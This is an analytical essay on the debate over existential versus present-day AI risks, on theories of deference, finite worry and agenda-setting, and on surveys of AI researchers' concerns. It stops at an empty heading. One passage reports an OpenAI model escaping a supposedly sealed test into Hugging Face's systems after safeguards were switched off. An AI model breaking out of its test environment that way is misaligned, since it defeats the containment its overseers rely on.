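# How experts shape public understanding of AI risk, and whether trusting them leads to neglect of present problems

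## The dispute over which AI risks deserve attention

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and campaigners have argued publicly over which risks from artificial intelligence (AI) governments and citizens should attend to. Some warn of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Others point to present harms, also called near-term or immediate risks, which AI already causes or is about to cause. These include biased decisions, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound of real people), fraud, job loss and harm to children. Many people worry about both, so much of the dispute is about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other risks.

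Two claims in this dispute are easily confused. The distraction claim is that warnings of existential risk draw attention away from present harms. The deference claim is that people who trust experts to deal with AI risk leave the matter to them, so present harms go unaddressed. Deference here means accepting an expert's judgement without assessing the reasons for it. Critics of the warnings have made the distraction claim often and forcefully, while the deference claim is mostly implied in remarks about whom the public believes and why.

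### Three warnings and who signed them

The dispute took its present shape in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter cited both kinds of risk together, warning of propaganda and job losses and also of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also asked for new regulators, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and watermarks to tell synthetic media from real. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed at first, as Goudarzi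 (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the count later passed 31,000. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Elon Musk.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a much shorter text on a narrower subject. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, in which the signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let them see how many others shared it. More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, including Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI; and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis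 of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben and a US congressman, Ted Lieu, also signed. The statement does not mention present harms, but in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of grappling with "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" at the same time as the risk of extinction.

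On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a third text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which went further than a pause. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction gives a longer list of risks, which begins with people losing their economic role, freedom and dignity and ends with extinction. Almost 65,000 people signed within the month, according to the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They were a far more varied group than before, including eight Nobel laureates, Bengio and Hinton again, researchers employed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the actor Stephen Fry,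 Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed in May 2023, are not among the names the newsletter gives.

### The critics' case

The pause letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. They contrasted its "hypothetical risks" with three problems already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data without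 consent, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces existing prejudice, and the concentration of power in few hands. Margaret Mitchell of the AI firm Hugging Face, one of the statement's four writers, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The one-sentence statement drew the same response from the journal *Nature*, a more establishment critic. In June 2023 it ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the headline as an example of the wish to push existential risk aside. The editors called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and unconstructive, and asked for discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them. Early in 2024 Alex Hanna, a sociologist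 at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, listed such risks in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an article in Scientific American: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They accused corporate laboratories of producing research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

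These texts combine three arguments that do not depend on one another. A person can hold any one of them and reject the rest.

One argument that existential risk distracts from present harms is that attention and resources are scarce. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and funders must choose. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues add that people take cues from each other about what to attend to, so public discussion tends to gather around one subject. They also argue that rules designed for the wrong danger can do damage. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense if the aim is to stop an autonomous system from escaping human control, but they may get in the way of transparency or of measures against monopolies. The "Distraction Argument" in *Examining Popular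 Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also covers both attention and resources. None of these claims is based on measurement, and Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue superintelligence may draw policymakers and the public towards AI safety in general. The scarcity argument depends on whether the total attention that AI receives is fixed or can grow, which is an empirical question.

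Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the same argument in November 2026 without the scepticism about AI that usually accompanies it. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", and that AI is already a "superhuman researcher" in his own work. But he complained that a thousand other things will certainly happen, above all to jobs, and that nobody is working out policies to steer companies towards AI that supports workers instead of replacing them. He thought benefits such as AI tutoring and better health care were also getting too little attention. He said that if the panic settles on "it's going to kill us all", people will be unable to talk about anything else.

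Other critics focus on probability. Richards and colleagues think extinction by a rogue AI is possible but very unlikely, because before a superintelligence could do without humans, mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data-centre construction would all have to run without human labour. People would see each step towards such an economy and have a chance to intervene. They compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because damnation is infinitely bad. If a risk's importance is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do, and somebody treats extinction as infinitely bad, then extinction outranks every other problem at any probability above zero. They think nobody really reasons this way, since governments spend little on deflecting asteroids.

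Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that if the signatories of the one-sentence statement believe existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. In their view, the company heads' failure to do so suggests that these executives expect the danger later, if at all.

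Part of this scepticism is based on what AI could do in 2023 and early 2024. Richards and colleagues described models that were easily fooled and missed simple causal inferences, and Hanna and Bender denied that language models could reason at all. Those descriptions fit newer, improved models poorly. The point about mines and chip factories has held up better because it concerns the physical economy.

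Critics also argue that the warning serves the companies whose heads signed it, in at least two ways. The first, they say, is that a firm that talks about distant catastrophe can offer voluntary promises about it and so avoid rules on what its products do today. Hanna and Bender interpret the commitments that AI companies made to President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023 this way, calling them "toothless". Timnit Gebru, another of the *Stochastic Parrots* authors, repeated the charge in October 2026, saying in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that technology leaders were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. The second is that the warning works as advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. In May 2026 Bender described the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern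 of unsubstantiated claims of power", in a BBC article summarised in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) responded to such warnings in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He accepts that Coxon was sincere, but borrows an idea from Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar at University College London, that such claims may act as a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Ball also discusses who was to blame when an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly sealed test and into the systems of Hugging Face. News reports said the model had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that the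 failure was OpenAI's, because engineers had switched off safeguards and left the model a route to the internet.

The argument from interests does not settle on its own whether a warning is true. If a company profits from a warning, the public has reason to look for other evidence. The argument also applies poorly to some of the people involved. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers.

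### Which experts?

Both sides appeal to experts but mean different people. An expert may be a company insider, such as Altman or Amodei, who knows what a laboratory is building and has a stake in it. An academic AI researcher, such as Bengio, knows how the systems work but may have no training in law, economics or the study of institutions. A researcher on social effects, such as Hanna, studies how deployed systems affect people. These groups overlap. For example, Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay against making extinction a global priority, is a vice president at Google.

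Public lists of signatories obscure these distinctions. The Center for AI Safety sorts its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It lists Amodei and Hassabis, who run companies, alongside university professors in the first category, and Marian Rogers Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI, in the second. News interviews can have a similar effect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Coxon's standing to report what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think. But he complained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that journalists seldom separate what such a witness is in a position to know from what lies outside his expertise.

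Advice to trust the experts favours neither present harms nor extinction risk unless it specifies which experts. When Hinton's warnings filled the news in May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that "a litany of experts" had been warning of AI's present risks for many years. Hanna and Bender ask regulators to listen to scholars who practise peer review and resist hype, which is also advice about whom to trust. Ball reports that the US senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves warn of extinction. The same reasoning would support listening to researchers who study biased policing software.

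Ball sees deference in such exchanges, and writes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that most coverage in the autumn of 2026 assumed that those who make the technology "know best". The open letters differ on what roles specialists and everyone else should have. The pause letter's signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to write the safety rules. Gebru and colleagues objected that neither technology leaders nor academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should decide, and named migrants, gig workers, artists and content moderators as people who should have a say. By 2025 the Future of Life Institute was asking for public consent as well as scientific agreement.

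### From a statement to a government's decision

For either claim to be true, several things must happen between experts publishing a statement and a government neglecting a problem. The table lists these steps.

| Link | What the distraction claim needs | What the deference claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Experts warn of existential risk | Experts appear as the people who can deal with AI risk |
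| Coverage | Journalists give the warning space that present harms would otherwise have had | Journalists pass on the experts' authority without testing it |
| Public belief | People worry less about present harms, or rank them lower | People trust the experts and see less need to judge or act for themselves |
| Political pressure | Voters and campaigners demand less action on present harms | Voters and campaigners wait for the experts |
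| Government action | Governments do less about present harms than they would have done | Governments leave present harms to experts who are working on something else, or to nobody |

Each link needs its own evidence. Counts of news articles measure coverage, not what readers came to believe. An experiment in which people read a warning can show whether their worries shift, but not whether a parliament acts differently a year later. In polls, concern (how worried people say they are about an issue) can rise while salience (how high they rank it among all public problems) stays the same. Every step also requires a comparison with what would have happened without the warning. Growing fear of extinction is therefore not enough to show that people are being distracted from present harms, since attention to those harms may have grown too.

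The distraction and deference claims also depend on different emotions. Distraction requires a warning to frighten people enough to crowd out their other worries, whereas deference requires them to feel reassured, or at least to sense that competent people are handling the problem. The same statement could alarm some readers and reassure others, but evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other, and an alarmed public that demands strict rules for AI companies would count against the deference claim. The deference claim also has an extra step, because trust in experts on one subject has to make people passive about another. Someone may leave the question of superintelligence to computer scientists and still campaign against facial recognition in their own town.

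Warnings about AI risk could draw governments away from present harms without distracting the public. Hanna and Bender's complaint about the 2023 commitments concerns company executives who met the president, and such a meeting can change what officials work on without changing voters' minds. Experiments and polls showing that the public was not distracted would therefore not rule out an effect on governments, which could be found only in the record of what governments did.

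## Why trust in experts might lead to neglect, in theory

Philosophers, psychologists and media researchers have described several ways in which relying on experts, or fearing one danger, could lead people to neglect another danger. Hardly any of them were writing about AI. Their work on deference, trust and flood preparedness is relevant to the deference claim, and their work on limited worry and the news agenda to the distraction claim. Other researchers have tested most of these ideas, with mixed results.

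### When it is rational to defer

Nobody can check most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He concludes that holding them is not irrational, because a layperson who has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a belief also has good reasons to share it. The layperson's reasons are odd in that they show that the expert has done the necessary work without showing what the work revealed.

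Hardwig argues that a layperson may be unable to carry out an expert's inquiry, judge its results or even understand them. The layperson can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good. People who insist on judging everything for themselves end up with cruder beliefs, so rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

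Deference could lead to neglect because laypeople have little reason to argue if experts can always overrule them. In *Authority*, Willard (1990) accepts that going along with authorities is presumptively rational but warns that it "has the effect of foreclosing debate". Problems that the recognised experts do not raise may then never be discussed.

However, Hardwig restricts his argument to propositions for which there is evidence. Whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon is such a proposition, but evidence can only partly settle whether a parliament should spend its next free week on weapons or on biased welfare software. That choice depends on how likely and how severe each harm is and on what a law could do about it, and different specialists can help with these questions. It also depends on how much weight to give people whom software is harming now against people whom a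 future system might kill, and a computer scientist has no special authority on that. In a footnote, Hardwig treats moral reasoning separately, as a dialogue among presumed equals. His argument therefore supports deferring to experts about what AI can do, but not about which problem should come first.

Hardwig also allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, argues in bad faith or bows to pressure from colleagues. If experts disagree, he thinks a layperson must suspend belief or settle the matter on grounds that are not rational. Both exceptions apply to AI, where some of the best-known experts run companies and others contradict them. People who cannot tell which experts are right may still do nothing, but that neglect would come from confusion rather than trust.

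### Trust in place of knowledge

Hardwig describes what a rational person would do, while psychologists have studied whether real people rely on trust when they lack knowledge. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) asked 91 people to judge the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, and to rate how much they knew about each one and how much they trusted the authorities managing it. People with more trust saw less risk and more benefit in the hazards they knew little about, but trust had no significant connection with perceived risk for the hazards they knew well.

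AI seems to fit this pattern well, since few people can inspect a language model. But the theory does not clearly support the deference claim. If trust replaces knowledge only where knowledge is missing, it should calm people most about unfamiliar dangers such as loss of control over AI. Trust should have less effect on how people judge voice-cloning scams if they have received a call in a relative's cloned voice, because they already know something about that harm.

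The finding did not hold up when Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*. They had registered their main analysis in advance. Trust still went with lower perceived risk, but the link was slightly stronger when people felt they knew more. A rise of one standard deviation in trust went with a fall in perceived risk of 0.18 standard deviations when people felt they knew a lot about a hazard, and 0.15 when they felt they knew little. The difference is tiny, and it matters mainly because it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Results also varied between the hazards, which did not include AI. The original pattern appeared for asteroid impacts but was reversed for bicycles.

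Pauer and colleagues also found that trust was associated with a slightly larger drop in perceived risk when people felt they had less control over a hazard than they wanted (0.13 compared with 0.10). They suggest that people who cannot manage a danger themselves judge it by how well they expect someone powerful to manage it. They treat the result as exploratory because they had described the analysis only vaguely beforehand. If the result is right, the effect probably applies to AI, because hardly anyone outside AI laboratories has a say in what is built there.

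All of this concerns trust in the authorities who manage a hazard. Trust in people who warn about a hazard should have the opposite effect, and Pauer and colleagues note that trust can go with higher perceived risk where authorities issue warnings. The heads of AI companies both manage the hazard and warn about it. A person who trusts Sam Altman might conclude that AI is dangerous, because he says it is, or that it is safe enough, because he manages some of it. Survey questions about "trust in AI experts" don't separate these two kinds of trust.

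Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since seeing little danger may lead people to trust a regulator. Siegrist (2021) concludes in *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of this research, that trust matters more for some hazards and groups than for others, and that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes.

### Trust in flood defences

Research on natural hazards has also examined whether people act on the risks they see. In *The Risk Perception Paradox*, Wachinger, Renn and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies of floods, droughts, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, wildfires and landslides. They concluded that personal experience and trust in authorities and experts have the most influence on how people see such risks. The paradox is that people who see a serious risk often fail to prepare for it. Trust is one possible reason, because people who expect the authorities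 to act may wait for them to do so, even when they are worried.

The clearest cases involve floods. *Trust in authorities becomes particularly important when it comes to risk preparedness*, from the European disaster management project CARISMAND, summarises two of them. Dutch people with high trust in flood protection thought floods were less likely and less severe, and people who saw less risk were less willing to protect themselves. In Germany, people who trusted flood defences also took fewer precautions.

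The effect depends on whom people trust. *Trust and the communication of flood risks* (Seebauer and Babcicky, 2017) studied 2,007 flood-prone households in Austria. Households that trusted their local government tended to play down the risk, rely on outside help and become fatalistic or engage in wishful thinking. Those that trusted volunteer emergency workers tended to have a stronger sense of risk and less denial. *Risk communication and adaptive behaviour in flood-prone areas of Austria* describes a small group of homeowners who feared floods but felt unable to prepare for them. They trusted the existing dykes and reservoirs, and would have liked a brochure but would not pay for technical advice.

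Other evidence points the opposite way. *The Role of Trust in Disaster Risk Reduction*, a review of disaster research, reports that people who trust institutions before a disaster are more inclined to heed early warnings and are better prepared. Both sets of findings could hold if trust makes people more likely to act when an authority asks them to, and less likely when the authority seems to be acting for them. If so, the effect of trusting AI experts would depend heavily on what the experts ask of the public. An open letter that invites signatures could prompt a trusting reader to act, while a company's promise to test its own models could lead the same reader to do less.

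Flood research only partly supports the deference claim. It concerns people who neglect household precautions against the same hazard that an authority manages. The deference claim is about neglect of a different risk, and it covers political action as well as private precautions. For example, a homeowner who never buys watertight cellar windows may still vote for higher dykes. Relying on a dyke is also reasonable up to a point, because the dyke exists. Protections against AI risks are much less complete, so the same amount of trust could leave people more exposed.

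### Limited worry and limited attention

The best-known theory behind the distraction claim comes from research on climate change. In *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (2010), the psychologist Elke Weber describes a "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can worry only so much, so when they worry more about one risk, they worry less about others.

Her main evidence is an exercise that Hansen, Marx and Weber ran with farmers in Argentina and reported in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (2004). The farmers faced the same crop decisions in two scenarios, and in each they rated their worry about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. The second scenario added a forecast of an unfavourable season. Their worry about climate rose, but their worry about politics fell, although the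 political situation had not changed. This is suggestive, but the exercise was hypothetical, and in Weber's account the forecast came in the second round, so repetition might explain part of the drop.

Weber also cites polls in which the share of Americans who called climate change a "very serious" problem fell from 47% in April 2008 to 35% in October 2009, while the financial crisis put many people out of work. Such polls cannot show how much of the drop was due to the crisis, and Weber herself describes a growing gap between the political parties on climate over those years.

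The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test because it gave whole populations a new worry within weeks. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber (2023), tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China using surveys, news and Twitter posts. As worry about COVID-19 and attention to it rose, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

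Supplementary figures for an earlier version of that study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, show that on days with more COVID-19 cases, people thought less about terrorism and climate change, but thought, talked and worried more about jobs and the economy, which the pandemic was visibly damaging. A new threat can therefore draw attention to older problems if people see them as connected. Since extinction and deepfakes both involve AI, worry about extinction might draw attention to deepfakes, as the pandemic did to jobs. But it might draw attention away from them, as the pandemic did from terrorism, if readers see "superintelligence" and "a fake video of a classmate" as separate subjects.

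British data fit the idea that attention to a problem can fall without worry falling too. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. But the share of British tweets containing "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first months.

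The strongest recent evidence for finite worry also comes from Twitter. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) covers nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022. When COVID-19 surged, posts about climate change contained fewer words of fear and anxiety, even after the researchers controlled for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. But the wording of a post shows what someone chose to say in public that day, which is a poor measure of what they feared. I expect the surveys to measure worry more accurately because they asked people directly.

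Weber also describes a "single-action bias", in which people who worry about a risk take one step against it and then stop, presumably because the step relieves their worry. For example, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or insure their crops. This may be partly sensible, because a farmer with a full store has less need of insurance. If governments behave the same way, a single prominent measure on AI could use up the political will for others, whichever kind of risk it addressed.

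### What the news puts on the agenda

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people and governments think about, not what they think about them. In the study that gave the theory its name, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues these voters called important matched almost exactly the issues their news covered most. This match could not show whether the news shaped voters' priorities or followed them, so Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder (1982) edited television newscasts and showed them to volunteers over a week. Viewers whose newscasts included extra stories about weak national defences came to see defence as more important.

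Agenda-setting looks like a zero-sum contest partly because of how pollsters measure it. When they ask for the country's most important problem, one answer can gain share only if others lose it. In Gallup polling, 46% of Americans named terrorism the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and less than 1% did in August 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern*. Those figures show that other problems overtook terrorism, but not that Americans stopped fearing it. When pollsters ask about each issue separately, the total can rise or fall. Americans' average worry across 16 issues was lower in March 2026 than a year before, according to Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries*, so the total amount of worry is not fixed.

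Media researchers also apply the theory to which aspects of a single topic people have in mind. An expert's warning could therefore both raise AI as a whole above inflation or health care in people's minds and make extinction a larger part of what they associate with AI. Critics of the warnings usually point to the greater focus on extinction within AI, while their opponents point to the increased attention to AI as a whole.

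Suppose newspapers run 100 stories about AI a month, 80 of them about present harms. Experts then publish a warning, and coverage of AI triples while the share about present harms falls.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI stories a month | 100 | 300 |
| Share about present harms | 80% | 50% |
| Stories about present harms | 80 | 150 |
| Other AI stories | 20 | 150 |

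A critic can truthfully say that present harms' share of AI coverage has fallen by 30 percentage points, and a defender can reply, just as truthfully, that the number of stories about them has nearly doubled. With 300 stories in total, the number about present harms would fall below the original 80 only if their share dropped below about 27%.

Whether the share or the number of stories about present harms matters more depends on whether total attention to AI is fixed or can grow. A reader who gets through ten AI stories a month, however many are published, will see eight about present harms before the warning and five afterwards. A reader who sees a tenth of everything published will go from eight to fifteen. Similarly, a ministry with a fixed team of officials would split its time by share, while one that hires as AI rises up the agenda could do more about every AI problem. The warning could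 reduce coverage of present harms even if the number of stories about them rises from 80 to 150. If the spread of fraud and deepfakes would have produced 200 such stories anyway, the warning led to 50 fewer.

### How one worry might feed another

The opposing theory is that concern about one AI risk raises concern about others, and that action on one builds the means to deal with the rest. Psychologists call the spread of feeling from one threat to others affect generalisation. The research on COVID-19 and climate change offers some evidence for it. In the US data, people who worried more about the pandemic also supported climate policies more, even after the researchers allowed for political ideology. But some people may worry more about everything, which would produce the same pattern without one worry causing another.

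*Big bang, low bar*, by the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024), replies to *Nature*'s editorial against talk of AI doomsday and defends attention to both kinds of risk. The title refers to the safety rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when emergency staff treat many healthy people as possible heart patients to miss as few real cases as they can. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

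Price asks why people should not care about both short-term and long-term risks. He concedes that time and money are finite but thinks this makes it more useful to address the risks together, because separate camps of specialists waste effort. Regulation has to cover both kinds of risk, and decisions made now limit later choices.

Price also answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI catastrophe. He replies that risk managers often work from rough expert judgements. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. The second objection is that the rule would forbid almost anything if someone claimed a large enough disaster. Price accepts this in general but says the probabilities people claim for AI disaster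 are far from tiny.

This is a good argument against dismissing existential risk, but a much weaker answer to the distraction claim. The rule determines which risks to take seriously, but not how to divide money or parliamentary time among them. Present harms would meet any threshold because they are already happening. Price also recommends a joined-up approach without showing that governments adopt one.

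His argument also relies heavily on experts. He advises people to listen to those who warn, and to be sceptical of experts who are too dismissive, because a false reassurance would do far more harm than a false alarm. He dismisses attacks on the warners' motives unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Hardwig, by contrast, thinks questions about an expert's interests matter more for laypeople than for other experts, because laypeople cannot test the arguments themselves. On that view, the public is entitled to ask what a company gains from its warnings.

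The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh links the two kinds of risk more directly in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a very capable system causes a sudden collapse or takeover, with an accumulative one. On the accumulative path, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights weaken a society and make each other worse. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

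If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who works against disinformation or surveillance is also working against existential risk, and it makes little sense to treat the two as rivals. But her argument shows at most that it is plausible for present harms to build up to a collapse. Societies have absorbed much disruption without collapsing permanently, and small harms may stay small. Only some present harms contribute to this risk. A wrongful arrest is a grave injustice whether or not it weakens civilisation, but a government that ranked harms by their contribution to collapse might still give it low priority. Fixing every present harm also would not stop a decisive catastrophe, which may require different precautions.

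Whether action on one AI risk helps with others depends on the powers and staff that governments create, not on warnings alone. An agency that can inspect models, compel companies to report accidents and hire people who understand the technology could use those powers against discrimination as well as loss of control. A laboratory team that only tests whether models can evade shutdown would help much less with biased hiring software.

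### What each mechanism predicts for AI

Finite worry predicts that worry about present harms will fall after a warning, while spillover predicts that it will rise. Finite attention is compatible with either result, since people can worry as much as before about something they now seldom read about.

| Mechanism | What it predicts for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to experts | People let computer scientists decide which AI risks come first, as well as what AI can do | People accept experts' forecasts but want to set the priorities themselves |
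| Trust in place of knowledge or control | People who trust those managing AI see less danger in it, above all where they feel powerless | Trust makes no difference to perceived danger, or goes with more of it |
| Trust in protection | People who trust experts to handle AI take fewer precautions and campaign less | Trusting people are at least as active as others |
| Finite worry | Warnings of extinction reduce stated worry about present harms | That worry holds steady or rises |
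| Finite attention | People spend less time on present harms after a warning, even if they worry as much | Time spent on present harms holds steady or rises |
| Single-action bias | Governments take one visible step on AI and then lose interest | One measure leads to others |
| Agenda-setting | Heavy coverage moves AI up the list of public problems and ties it more closely to extinction | Neither AI's rank nor people's associations with it change |
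| Spillover | Concern about both kinds of risk rises together, and new institutions deal with both | Concern about one replaces the other, or new institutions cover only extreme risks |

Population averages can test the predictions about worry and attention, but they aren't enough to test the predictions about trust, which concern differences between people. A country could become both more trusting and less active without the trusting people being the inactive ones. Researchers would have to measure trust and action in the same individuals, and ask separately about trust in those who warn and trust in those who are supposed to be in control.

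## What AI researchers say when surveyed

The AI experts the public hears from most are company heads and a few famous scientists, such as Hinton and Bengio. Two large surveys show how far other AI researchers share their priorities, though the results can seem to conflict because the surveys asked different questions. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers what worries them most about AI, about 3% named existential risk. When AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers to estimate the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, the median answer was 5%, and more than a third answered 10% or higher. Both critics and defenders of the warnings can therefore find a figure to quote.

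### An open question about worries

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the UCL results. The team suspected that a few powerful voices dominate public debate about AI and wanted to know whether ordinary researchers agree. No register of AI researchers exists, so the team collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The papers were posted between January 2020 and February 2024 to a preprint server, a website for sharing research before peer review. They had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, without offering payment. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 of them.

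About 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government. They came from 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, and 81% were men. Besides people who build AI models, the group includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

Most questions were multiple choice, but people could answer "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, with some replies placed in two or three. The table gives a selection.

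| Worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, for example by criminals | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values and under human control) | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
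| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure for existential risk a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term dangers. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people will use it.

However, the replies were split into 51 categories, which makes every share look small. Bias, perhaps the best known present harm, came only about one percentage point ahead of existential risk, and fraud came well behind it. Several categories also overlap with existential risk. Adding alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment (1.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) brings the total to 12%, if no reply is counted twice. Worries about use also add up, with nearly 25% of replies mentioning malicious use, misuse, overuse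 or uncritical use, roughly twice the share for advanced AI even on this generous count.

Ananya Karanam, the main coder, similarly writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. Karanam also found that few people who mentioned misuse explained what they meant. A researcher who feared that terrorists would design a virus and one who feared fake photographs could both have written "misuse", so these replies do not all concern present harms.

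Researchers' concerns varied with what they expected from AI. In the survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Only 2% of the first group worried most about hype, compared with 10% of the second. Women were more likely than men to name bias (8% versus 4%).

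### What researchers think of the public

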